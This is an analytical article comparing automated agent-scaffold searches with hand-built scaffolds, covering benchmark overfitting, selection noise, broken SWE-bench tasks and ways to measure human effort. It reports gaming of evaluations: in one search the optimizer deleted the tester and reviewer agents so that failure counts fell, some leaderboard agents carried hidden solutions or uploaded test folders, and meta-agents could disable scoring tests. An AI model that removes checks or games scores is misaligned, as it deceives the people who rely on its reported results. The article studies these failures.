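A search can return a scaffold that scored well by luck, or one that suits the tasks in the search set but few others. Tuning a scaffold by hand against a benchmark carries the same risks. In several studies, discovered scaffolds kept some of their gains on new tasks, but in one test on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, the gain over the seed scaffold disappeared. There is even less evidence about how well the leading hand-built scaffolds do on tasks their developers never saw.

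### Choosing a lucky winner

Gideoni and colleagues measured how much a scaffold's score varies by chance. They collected 100 answers to every question in the 2025 AIME and used them to simulate many test runs of a majority vote over five samples. They estimate that a tester must repeat each of the 30 questions more than 60 times to bring the standard deviation of the score down to 0.5 points, while the searches they studied used three repeats.

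This kind of noise shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so with three repeats the standard deviation is about 0.5 × √(60/3), or 2.2 points. If a search tests 50 equally good scaffolds whose errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score is on average 2.25 standard deviations, or about 5 points, above the true value.

| Repeats per question | Standard deviation | Apparent lead of the best of 50 | Answers to grade |
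|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 points | 5.0 points | 4,500 |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | 15,000 |
| 60 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 90,000 |

It is fair to assume that the noise is independent across scaffolds, because it comes from the model's random answers to a fixed list of questions, and each scaffold gets its own answers. An average over 90 answers is also close to normally distributed. The assumption of equal quality is doubtful, because some designs are better than others. If the scaffolds' true scores also had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the winner would appear to lead the average candidate by about 7.1 points, and half of that lead would be real. Noise on this scale inflates the winning score, but the search can still find a better-than-average scaffold.

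Between the 2024 and 2025 competitions, the discovered scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy and majority voting lost about 5%, so the predicted 5 points would account for much of the difference. Harder questions could also explain some of the difference if they hurt complicated scaffolds more. But the discovered scaffolds also scored lower when Gideoni and colleagues reran them ten times on the 2024 questions, which had guided the search. Difficulty can't explain that drop, because the questions were the same.

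### Re-testing only the leaders

Testing every candidate 60 times would take 20 times as many answers as the usual three repeats. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade instead, which tests all the candidates on a few samples and then re-tests only the best ones on more. For example, a search could give all 50 scaffolds three repeats and the top ten another ten repeats. That takes 7,500 answers, half as many as giving all 50 scaffolds ten repeats.

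The final choice should be based on the new scores, since the old ones were used to select the ten scaffolds. The best new score will still be too high on average, by about 1.9 points if the ten finalists are equally good, so the winner needs one more test before anyone reports its accuracy. Gideoni and colleagues recommend using at least 300 graded questions for that test, counting repeats, and reporting a 95% confidence interval.

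They also propose a different way to pick the winner, the probability of dominance, which is the chance that one run of a scaffold scores higher than one run of every rival. With three scaffolds and ten runs of each, there are 1,000 ways to take one run from each scaffold. A scaffold's probability of dominance is the share of these in which it comes first, with ties split between the scaffolds at the top.

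Their example shows how this can differ from choosing the best average. One scaffold always scores 20%. Another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise, averaging 20.8%. The steady scaffold has the lower average but wins nine comparisons out of ten.

The better choice depends on the use. Someone who will run the scaffold once would probably prefer the steady one, but a company with thousands of tasks would solve slightly more of them with the erratic one. The measure is more clearly useful for showing when a search has no real winner. If 50 scaffolds are equally good, each has a probability of about 2%, whereas a ranking by average score always puts one of them on top.

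Gideoni and colleagues' careful search used the cascade and the probability of dominance together to find the scaffold that matched the vote of ten, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### Fitting the design to the tasks

Extra repeats don't help when a scaffold has adapted to its search tasks. Suppose an agent fails a task because a data file uses semicolons instead of commas, and the meta-agent adds a warning about semicolons to the prompt. The agent may now solve that task every time. Re-testing will confirm the gain, but only new tasks can reveal that the warning is useless for nearly every other file.

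*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* tests evolved scaffolds on tasks that were not used to develop them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best scaffold it produced, and 34 for the final measurement. On those 34 tasks, the three models averaged 63.2% with both the seed scaffold and the evolved ones.

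The table compares these results with the gains from the main experiment, where the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks. The two columns come from separate searches.

| Base model | Gain on the search's own tasks | Gain on 34 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 points | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5 points | −1.4 points |
| Average | 2.1 points | 0.0 points |

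Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a sharp contrast between the two experiments and conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting, which is too strong for the figures. A badly overfitted scaffold should do much better on its search tasks, but the average gain there was only 2.1 points. A simpler reading is that this version of the search found little that helped on any tasks.

The held-out set is also very small, with only 34 tasks. Each task is worth 2.9 points, and a score of 63% has a standard error of about 8 points for a single run. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of that noise, as does averaging over two runs and three models. If the old and new scaffolds got different results on six tasks in each run, the average difference would have a standard error of about 3 points, even assuming the six comparisons (two runs on each of three models) were independent.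 A real improvement of five points could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

Another problem was that the validation set had only ten tasks. Each task moved the score by 10 points, so the choice among the evolved scaffolds was largely a matter of chance. The search may have produced a better scaffold than the one chosen for the final test.

Automated design did better in other held-out tests. Ursekar and colleagues' optimizers removed an average of 13% of the seed's failures on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks. On unseen SWE-bench tasks, HGM kept 5.3 points of its 8.2-point gain. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench did well on Polyglot, but the scaffold from Agentic Harness Engineering gained almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified. Gains over a seed can carry over to new tasks, but the share that carries over varies from one search to the next.

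### People tune to benchmarks too

An engineer who edits a prompt, reruns the benchmark and keeps the edit if the score rises is running a search by hand. The engineer probably tries fewer versions than an automated search would, so luck inflates the score less. But people seldom record how many versions they tried, so nobody can estimate the inflation afterwards.

ForgeCode, which has the highest reported score in the Meta-Harness comparison, has described this process in unusual detail. Its staff found the agent fast and reliable in daily use, and the company expected it to do well on Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do (Part 2)*, the first score was about 25%. After the company fixed seven kinds of failure, the agent reached 78.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second round of fixes brought it to 81.8% with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

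The agent's makers already liked it before its score rose 53 points, which suggests that much of the work went into adapting it to the test conditions. For example, the first round of changes included a non-interactive mode. An agent that stops to ask questions may be pleasant to work with, but it fails when nobody is there to answer, so this fix should help in any unattended job. Other changes may help only on these 89 tasks, and we can't tell from the scores which ones those are.

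ForgeCode says its work generalized across models instead of overfitting to one run. Its scores with three models are good evidence that the scaffold doesn't depend on one model's behavior, but they all come from the same benchmark, and a scaffold full of hints about those tasks would help every model. Several of ForgeCode's trials also used solutions downloaded from the internet.

Other developers broke the rules more directly. Terminal-Bench's maintainers report that OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, contained encrypted solutions in its program file. They removed it from the leaderboard, and the company apologised. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's test folder during setup, which the company called an accident. The maintainers removed that entry too and invited QuantFlow to submit again. Such cases affect research because papers often copy the scores of hand-built baselines from a leaderboard.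 If a copied score is too high, an automated search that followed the rules looks worse than it is.

### Is searching on the test benchmark acceptable?

In the Terminal-Bench experiment for Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final test. They call this standard practice on the benchmark and cite accounts by the software company Warp, ForgeCode and the makers of Terminus-KIRA, who had all revised their scaffolds against it. They also argue that the benchmark is so small and expensive that setting tasks aside for the final test would have weakened the search.

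They treat Terminal-Bench as a discovery problem: they look for a scaffold that does well on a hard public benchmark and accept that it is specialised to that benchmark. To check for overfitting, they read the evolved code and searched it automatically for text from particular tasks.

This defence is reasonable for the comparison with Terminus-KIRA. Both sides could test on the tasks before the final score, so neither side alone had the advantage of knowing the benchmark. It is less clear whether they used this access equally, because Lee and colleagues report how many scaffolds a typical search tests, but we don't know how many versions KIRA's engineers tried.

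The defence can't support a claim about command-line tasks in general. A search for copied text will find an answer pasted into a prompt, but not a general-sounding rule that happens to suit several of the 89 tasks, or a candidate that won by luck. Lee and colleagues rightly point out that people can read a scaffold's code and spot crude memorisation, which is much harder to do with a model's weights. But a reader can't tell from the code alone whether a sensible rule would also help on other tasks.

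Their practical objection to splitting the benchmark also has some merit. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so using more for testing leaves fewer for the search. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues split it, they had 45 tasks to learn from and too few test tasks to measure a modest gain. In text classification, where data are plentiful, Lee and colleagues kept the test sets separate. Their best candidate scored 56.7% on the search set, and the scaffold they selected scored 48.6% on the test sets. Some of that gap may reflect harder test questions, but the search score alone would have led readers to expect too much.

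### Have leaderboard scaffolds faced fresh tasks?

No published study appears to have run several leaderboard scaffolds with the same base model on tasks their developers had never seen. Such a test is needed to measure how much human tuning carries over to new tasks.

Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on the original and corrected versions of Terminal-Bench. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. For 19 agents, that corresponds to a typical shift of one or two places. This suggests that the faulty tasks did little to distort the ranking, but it is weak evidence about overfitting, because the corrected version contains the same 89 tasks and only 28 of them changed. A scaffold that had adapted to the 61 unchanged tasks would have kept its advantage on them.

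Terminal-Bench 3.0, whose harder tasks cover seven domains, offers a better opportunity to check whether a scaffold keeps its lead from the old tasks. The first published chart doesn't allow this, because each of its eight models appears with only one scaffold. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% with Codex and Fable 5 scored 33.8% with Claude Code, but these figures don't show what either model would have scored in the other product, in Terminus-KIRA or in a discovered scaffold.

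The re-test that comes closest to fair compared HGM's agent with SWE-agent on 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks. Both ran GPT-5 mini, and their scores differed by one task. HGM's search had not used those tasks, but SWE-agent's developers could have, because the benchmark had been public for well over a year. Even this test was therefore stricter for HGM's automatically designed scaffold than for the hand-built one.

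### What OpenAI's audits change

Many of the comparisons between searches and human designs use SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024 and has since stopped using. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

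The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one problem is to improve diagrams of Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check features that the description doesn't mention. The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

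That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. If nobody could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. mini-SWE-agent has already reached 82.0% with Claude Opus 4.7, so even an excellent new scaffold would beat it by at most 1.6 points.

OpenAI also found that newer models were trained on some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, over up to 15 turns, for what they could reproduce. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix from little more than the problem's identifier. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to a later release of the software.

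These faults don't automatically favour either scaffold in a comparison, since both face the same tests and, if they use the same base model, have access to the same memorised material. The older comparisons still have some value, but small leads are even weaker evidence than they seemed. The Darwin Gödel Machine solved two fewer tasks than OpenHands out of 200, and HGM solved eight more than mini-SWE-agent out of 500. With about 82 faulty problems in the full set, a few lucky matches with the hidden tests could account for either gap.

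A search may also benefit from the faults in ways that an ordinary user can't. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed hidden tests to the model that proposed changes, which could learn what kinds of unstated detail the tests tend to require. The developers looked for memorised answers, but a general habit of supplying such detail would be harder to notice.

Memory is a separate problem, because a prompt can affect how much a model recalls. OpenAI's questioner got the models to reveal more by varying its approach. A search that rewards high scores could unintentionally favour prompts that help the model recall a fix it has already seen. Nobody has shown that this happened in a scaffold search, but the possibility means that a proper test needs tasks that are new to the model as well as to the search. The 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks were new to HGM's search, but GPT-5 mini may have seen them in training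 because they come from the same public repositories.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now rates SWE-bench Verified as flawed. It also significantly upgraded its scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026. Researchers who take a baseline from Epoch's results should check whether the score predates the upgrade. Otherwise, they may mistake the effect of a scaffold change for a better model.

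### The replacement had the same trouble

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then described an audit of that benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

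Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. If no model could pass any of the 249 tasks the engineers judged broken, the highest possible score would be 65.9%. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 105 of them. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

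Weak tests are a particular risk in a scaffold search. A scaffold that stops as soon as a patch looks good enough will pass weak tests at a lower cost than one that works carefully, so the search will keep it. Human developers who tune against the same score face the same incentive, but they are more likely to notice the problem if they also use the agent for their own work.

### Deleting the agents that report failures

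A search can also exploit a poorly designed score without adapting to any particular task. In *Automating Algorithm Discovery* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues describe a case from the University of California, Berkeley, where they used OpenEvolve to improve a team of three agents that writes small programs such as games. One agent writes the code, one writes tests and one reviews the result.

A language model read the record of each run and marked which of 14 kinds of failure had occurred, such as agents ignoring each other or skipping a check. With n failures, the score was

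1/(1 + n).

The original team had 38 failures over six tasks, or about 6.3 per task, for a score of 0.136. After 46 rounds, the search had raised the score to 0.50, equivalent to one failure per task. The new design added quick syntax checks before the review, a fourth agent to verify the code and tests, and instructions for each agent to stick to its own job.

Cemri and colleagues then let the search choose the number and combination of agents. It returned a team of two coders, with no tester or reviewer. Because this team did no checking, checking failures disappeared from the record and the score again reached about 0.5. But the programs did worse when Cemri and colleagues evaluated them directly.

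The sensible design and the useless one thus got nearly the same score. This casts some doubt on the first result too, since Cemri and colleagues give no figures for how well either team's programs worked. One of the most effective changes was telling the coder not to plan, review or explain. That may have improved the code, or it may only have left less text in which the model could find a failure.

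Testing on held-out tasks would not have exposed the deletion, because a team without a reviewer has few review failures on any task. The damage showed only in a separate measure, the quality of the finished programs. Cemri and colleagues recommend strict rules for such a search, including a ban on removing verification, but someone has to know before the search begins which parts of a design need that protection.

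## How much human engineering is hidden on each side?

Forbidding a search from deleting its own checks is human work that improves the result, but the effort reported for a search usually includes only the computation in the final run. Work on hand-built scaffolds also goes unreported, because a paper or repository mostly presents the version that succeeded. A comparison at equal effort therefore has to start by listing what people contributed to each side.

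### What goes into a hand-built scaffold

| Input | What it includes | What usually stays public |
|---|---|---|
| Design hours | reading failed runs, writing prompts and code | dates of code changes |
| Discarded versions | ideas that developers tried and dropped | old code, a few remarks in a paper |
| Benchmark runs | every test of an earlier version | the final score |
| Borrowed ideas | published designs and the team's own earlier agents | citations |
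| User feedback | bug reports, requests, code from volunteers | discussion pages and credits |
| Coding assistants | code and advice from language models | sometimes a label on the change |

Borrowed ideas can be the largest part of the human engineering behind an agent. SWE-bench's news page dates the 100-line mini-SWE-agent to July 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the same team's larger SWE-agent. A log of the time spent on mini-SWE-agent alone would leave out that earlier work.

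Aider, the open-source coding program that the Darwin Gödel Machine beat on Polyglot, is the clearest example of the last two rows of the table. Aider's *Release history* credits outside contributors for more than half of the changes in version 0.85.0. Most of these are small, such as support for the MATLAB language, but together they add up to a lot of free testing and repair. Aider also writes much of its own code, usually 70% to 80% of the new code in recent releases, though its share has ranged from 21% to 92%.

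"Hand-built" is a loose term when a language model edits the scaffold and the improved scaffold helps with the next edit, much as in a self-improving agent. People still decide what to ask for and which changes to keep. A full count of the effort behind a hand-built agent would therefore include the model's token bill as well as the developers' hours.

### What goes into a search

| Input | What people do |
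|---|---|
| Search space | decide what the search may change |
| Seed | write the first working scaffold |
| Starting library | choose and program known designs |
| Meta-agent prompt | explain the task and warn about common mistakes |
| Scoring code | choose tasks, write tests, protect the score from tampering |
| Editable framework | build software whose parts a program can safely replace |
| Hyperparameter tuning | set the number of rounds, time limits and similar options |
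| Failed runs | find out why a search crashed or went nowhere, then restart it |

A simple seed can make the human engineering behind an automatically designed agent look smaller than it is. Lin and colleagues started Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) from a scaffold with a single shell tool and describe the human contribution as minimal. They chose a simple seed because one already adapted to the benchmark would have made it hard to tell where a gain came from. But the seed ran inside NexAU, a human-built framework that keeps seven kinds of component in separate files. Lin and colleagues also made the scoring program, run records and model settings read-only so that the meta-agent couldn't raise its score by disabling the tests or switching to a better model. AHE's exploration agent brought in further human work by reading public scaffolds.

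NexAU is a general framework that other projects can use, so it would be unfair to count all the work behind it as part of this one search. The same is true of the work behind benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers checked the tasks, with three people reviewing each one, which makes at least 1,500 reviews for the 500 tasks. That work can be left out of a comparison only if both sides could use the scores.

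The work in the last two rows of the table usually goes unrecorded, but Gideoni and colleagues recorded some examples while comparing ShinkaEvolve and other searches with simple sampling. ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings. At its defaults it couldn't compete with simple sampling on the mathematical problems, so they limited how long its models could reason and changed how it divided and reused its programs. They also rewrote Meta Agent Search's prompt by hand to suit the AIME competition, and dropped a different meta-agent after it did worse. Another system, OpenEvolve, failed to finish on three of nine problems. None of this took much work, but an unadjusted search might have lost to simple sampling by more.

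### The same search with and without expert hints

Gideoni and colleagues also measured how much a search's result can depend on the person who wrote its prompt. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for this task states the best known sum, 2.635, and suggests using circles of different sizes, with larger ones in the middle and carefully placed ones at the corners and edges. It also recommends a particular software library for adjusting the radii.

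ShinkaEvolve ran three times with the expert prompt and three times with a minimal one that described the task and supplied code for checking a solution. Everything else stayed the same, including the starting program. The search reached its published result in all three runs with the expert prompt, but in only one of the three with the minimal prompt.

Six runs are too few to rule out chance. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, all three expert-prompt runs would be among the successes one time in five. The direction of the effect is still believable, because the hints describe features of good solutions.

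Gideoni and colleagues suspect that somebody ran ShinkaEvolve, looked at its typical mistakes and added hints to prevent them. Such hints would help ShinkaEvolve more than a search that makes those mistakes less often and usually fails for other reasons. When the team gave the expert prompt to their two simple methods, both did slightly worse. The sum of radii fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling, and from 2.636 to 2.621 for the version that shows the model some earlier programs.

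A different kind of human help, an improved prompt, worked better. With that prompt and 1,000 attempts, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's result. The prompt included a function that calculates the largest possible radii exactly, and ShinkaEvolve's default setup already had an approximate version. Someone comparing the two methods without accounting for such details could easily credit the search algorithm with a programmer's work.

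### Changing the problem instead of the search

People also choose which solutions a search can reach, and this choice can matter more than the search algorithm. Gideoni and colleagues showed this on a problem called the uncertainty inequality.

For a function f with Fourier transform f̂, let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The problem is to find the largest constant C for which

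A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C

holds for every even function f that satisfies f(0) ≤ 0 and f̂(0) ≤ 0. Any permitted function provides an upper limit on C, so a search looks for functions that make the product small. Mathematicians had already simplified this by considering only functions of the form

f(x) = Σ αₙ H₄ₙ(√(2π) x) e^(−πx²),

where the H₄ₙ are known polynomials. These functions are their own Fourier transforms, so the search only has to choose the coefficients αₙ.

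With four terms in the sum, the best limit before these searches was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, a closed system, had lowered it to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods matched that. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors and allowed eight terms instead of four. With these changes and the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all found a limit of 0.3482.

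The searches had improved the old limit by 0.0002, and the new formulation improved it by another 0.0039, about 20 times as much. Under each formulation, all three methods gave the same result to four decimal places. On the circle problem, Gideoni and colleagues made the formulation worse by capping every radius at 0.1, and all three methods stopped at 2.514, compared with about 2.64 for good solutions without the cap.

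These are mathematical problems, and the old formulation of the uncertainty inequality may have been unusually restrictive. But scaffold searches also depend on how people formulate the problem. A prompt optimizer can't add a tool, and AFlow could build on an operator that runs tests only because its designers had supplied one. A search that can rewrite all the code has more freedom, but people still choose its tasks and how to score them.

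### A plain agent in the place of a human designer

Hidden human work on the search side makes automated design seem to take less effort than it does. A study can also favour the search by putting too little work into the hand-built agent. ADIAS, the search by Jiang and colleagues (August 2026), beat the study's hand-built agent by 26 points on average, but that was a plain ReAct agent, the standard design that alternates between reasoning and acting. The ReAct agent's strategy and code stayed fixed, while every search had ten rounds of revision and could pick its best candidate using separate validation tasks.

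ADIAS also had the advantage of searching the web before the first round. It looked for descriptions of the benchmark, common failures and promising strategies, but not for test answers. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of this search by running ADIAS without it on three benchmarks.

| Task | Plain ReAct agent | ADIAS without web search | Full ADIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ-Bench) | 75.0 | 75.0 | 81.3 |
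| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 70.9 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| Crafting game (TextCraft) | 38.0 | 61.0 | 91.0 |
| Average | 61.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

Without web search, ADIAS's average lead falls from 27.5 points to 11.6, so more than half of the lead depended on material that a human designer could have read in an afternoon. The remaining 11.6-point lead is over an agent that nobody revised.

The plain agent did surprisingly well against the four rival searches, scoring 75.0 on the customer-service tasks while they scored between 12.5 and 59.4. That test had only 32 tasks, but the plain agent also scored slightly higher than all four on a larger set of 115 tasks, with 68.7% compared with 67.8% for AHE, the best of them. If an untuned agent can match several searches, a tuned one might have come much closer to ADIAS.

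Results with other base models also suggest that nobody adjusted the plain agent. On the 32 customer-service tasks, it scored 84.4% with GLM-5.2 but 15.6% with Hy3-Preview. ADIAS reached 84.4% with Hy3-Preview, so that model can evidently do the tasks, and the plain agent probably had a fault in how it communicated with it. An engineer who read a few of the failed conversations would have had a good chance of finding the fault.

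Jiang and colleagues accurately call this agent a fixed, non-automated baseline. Comparing ADIAS with it shows what ADIAS adds to a common design, but not the best that people could do with the same 150 training episodes, because no person had them.

### How could researchers measure the effort?

The most direct way to measure human effort is a time log kept during the work, like the record of Schulhoff's 20 hours of prompt writing. Asking developers afterwards is much less reliable. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and not on others. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with the tools. If a developer correctly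 judged that a task would take 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 minutes with AI but felt like 80. The experiment measured beliefs about a tool's effect rather than about total hours, but it is a good reason to distrust a paper's estimate that the design work took "about two weeks".

Commit histories are the next best source. A commit is a saved set of changes to a program's code, with a date, an author and a short message. Researchers can estimate working time by grouping commits less than, for example, two hours apart into one session and adding an allowance for the work before the first. Commits at 10:00, 10:40 and 12:10 would then count as 2 hours and 10 minutes, plus perhaps half an hour. This method misses time spent reading logs, talking or waiting for a benchmark to finish. Commit frequency also varies, since some people commit once a day while Aider automatically commits the changes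 it makes. The messages may also be uninformative. The latest message on several files in Aider's benchmark folder is "copy".

Contributor counts are a poor measure of hours worked. Trendshift's *Aider-AI/aider* lists 171 contributors, but someone who corrected one line counts as much as someone who worked on the program every day. The number is useful mainly as a sign that a project had outside help.

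Automated searches leave better records than human designers do. AHE saved each edit as a commit and recorded the reasons for it, so anyone with its experiment log could reconstruct the whole run. But such a log covers only one run. If the researchers tried earlier versions of the search, readers won't see them unless the researchers release those logs too.

Token counts are exact, but they can leave out part of the work. Jiang and colleagues report that ADIAS used 8.1 million tokens on the customer-service benchmark to diagnose failures and edit the agent, compared with 3.1 million for Meta-Harness. Those totals exclude the agents' own attempts at the tasks, which can use more tokens than any other part of a search. A higher count also doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. Without its web search, ADIAS used 12.5 million tokens and scored lower.

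When there are no records at all, software engineers sometimes estimate effort from the size of the finished program. COCOMO, a model that Barry Boehm published in 1981, has a basic version for small, familiar projects:

E = 2.4 · L^1.05,

where L is the number of lines of code in thousands and E is the effort in person-months of 152 hours. Boehm found that the basic model came within a factor of two on only about 60% of his own sample of projects. It also dates from long before coding assistants.

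Cost models work especially badly for small scaffolds. For 100 lines of code, COCOMO gives about 33 hours. SrcLog's automatically generated page *mini-swe-agent* puts the cost of building mini-SWE-agent at $637,100. At $100 an hour, that would be more than 6,000 hours, nearly 200 times the COCOMO estimate. The higher figure presumably covers the whole repository, not only the core loop.

### An estimate for Aider

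Aider's public history is detailed enough to try several of these methods on one scaffold. In May 2024, Aider (2024) reported a score of 26.3% on SWE-bench Lite. The previous highest reported score was 20.3%, by Amazon's agent. Two days later, Aider (2024) reported that its repository had about 4,000 commits and 14,219 lines of code. Aider itself had made 15% of the commits, which leaves about 3,400 by people. A file in the project's benchmark folder dates from 28 June 2023, so the project was at least 47 weeks old.

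| Method | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | one person, 10 to 40 hours a week for 47 weeks | 470 to 1,880 hours |
| Human commits | 10 to 60 minutes for each of 3,400 commits | 570 to 3,400 hours |
| COCOMO | 14,219 lines of code | about 5,900 hours |

The highest figure is more than 12 times the lowest. The low end is unlikely, since about 70 human commits a week looks more like a full-time job than a hobby. The COCOMO estimate is probably too high for a modern Python program written by a small group. A total between 1,000 and 3,500 hours seems most plausible, but the ranges in the first two rows depend on guesses about working hours and commit habits. The full list of commit times could help narrow them.

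It is even harder to say how many of those hours count as scaffold design. At least a fifth of the lines are tests of Aider's own code, and others provide a graphical interface and voice input, which don't improve benchmark scores. But the program for running SWE-bench is in a separate Aider repository, so the main repository's commit count leaves out at least some of the benchmark work.

The finished code also gives a poor idea of how much work its authors replaced. Aider's own commits had inserted about 4,800 lines, but only 1,022 lines in the repository were still attributed to it. Automatic reformatting accounts for some of the difference, and later rewriting presumably accounts for much of the rest. Five files contain different formats for a model's edits, including a list of changes and a complete new copy of the edited file. A developer who needed only one format, and knew in advance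 which would work best, could have skipped most of that work.

For commercial scaffolds with no public development history, such as Claude Code, outsiders can't make even this rough an estimate.

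## How can human hours be weighed against search compute?

Even with an exact log of a designer's hours, researchers need an exchange rate to decide how much computation counts as equal effort. They can convert through money, elapsed time or the number of scored evaluations each side receives, and the answers differ widely. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. At $100 an hour, that money would pay for 220 hours of an engineer's work, but an engineer working full-time for the same two weeks would put in only 80.

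### Money, time and feedback

Money is the most obvious common unit. At $100 an hour, Schulhoff's 20 hours of prompt writing would cost $2,000, nearly the cost of seven $300 runs of Meta Agent Search. The result depends heavily on whose wage is used. The Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 would buy 440 hours of human work at $50 an hour, but 110 hours at $200.

Equal spending can also give the two sides very different amounts of feedback. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a $300 run of Meta Agent Search evaluates about 50 scaffolds. At 128 questions per scaffold, that is about 6,400 graded answers. An engineer paid $100 an hour would use up the $300 in three hours, leaving nothing for testing.

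Elapsed time matters to a company with a deadline, but comparing by it favours whichever side can do more at once. In Agentic Harness Engineering, Lin and colleagues completed 1,780 runs in about 32 hours by running up to 96 copies of their agent at the same time. If the runs averaged 20 minutes each, running them one after another would have taken about 25 days. A team of engineers can't speed up its work nearly as much by adding people. Two searches with the same budget can also take different amounts of time. With $20 per mathematical problem, ShinkaEvolve needed about 10 hours, while the two simple sampling methods needed one to three.

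Counting scored evaluations avoids wages and prices. Gideoni and colleagues budgeted their scaffold searches this way because testing the candidates is usually the main expense. The measure works less well for a contest with people, who use feedback differently from programs. An engineer who spent one minute on each of 6,400 graded answers would need about 107 hours, but might find the main fault after reading five of them. The count leaves out the thinking between tests, so an engineer could spend a week on one idea without adding to it. Evaluations also vary in size, from a single reading question to an hour of work at a command line.

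### What searches cost

Some papers report money and others report time, so even comparing one search with another can require a conversion.

| Search | Cost or time | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold searches in general | $1 to $10 | scoring one scaffold |
| Meta Agent Search, one question-answering subject | about $300 | 30 rounds, about 50 scaffolds |
| ShinkaEvolve, one mathematical problem | $20, about 10 hours | 500 to 800 rounds |
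| Meta-Harness | a few hours | about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | about 32 hours | 10 rounds, 1,780 agent runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | about $22,000, two weeks | 80 rounds |

Gideoni and colleagues give a general range of $1 to $10, depending on the base model. Meta Agent Search falls in the middle, at about $6 per scaffold.

Scaffolds are expensive to search for because each one calls a language model every time it runs, and a coding scaffold may call it dozens of times per task. The programs in ShinkaEvolve's row pack circles into a square and cost almost nothing to run, so $20 is enough for hundreds of candidates. The table's figures generally leave out salaries and failed runs.

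### Why an exchange rate soon goes out of date

If human hours are matched to search compute by dollar cost, the number of hours can depend heavily on which model the researchers pick. In Vals AI's tests with mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.1 both solved 82.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but Opus cost $2.42 per task and Muse Spark cost $0.35. At those prices, a search that tested 30 scaffolds on all 500 tasks would cost $36,300 with Opus and $5,250 with Muse Spark. At $100 an hour, those budgets would pay for 363 and about 52 hours of human work.

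Better models also help both the search and the engineer, though not necessarily by the same amount. An exchange rate between hours and compute that was fair when the researchers ran their experiment may therefore be wrong by the time anyone reads the paper. Readers can apply their own rate if the paper reports hours, tokens and evaluations separately.

### When does a search pay for itself?

A user who only wants the cheaper scaffold can compare total costs without settling the question of equal effort. El and colleagues did this for their versions of Meta Agent Search. They asked how many questions a discovered scaffold must answer before its cost per correct answer, including search costs, falls below that of the best hand-built design in the starting library.

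The search recovered its cost only on DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions on each, and only when the meta-agent was shown none of its earlier designs. It never did so under the other two rules for showing earlier designs, or on MGSM and GPQA under any rule. The discovered scaffolds cost more per question than the hand-built ones on average, and their gains in accuracy were usually too small to make up for it. Showing the meta-agent every earlier design was the most expensive rule. It produced the scaffolds with the highest average running cost, and each new design cost more to write than the last because the prompt grew with each round.

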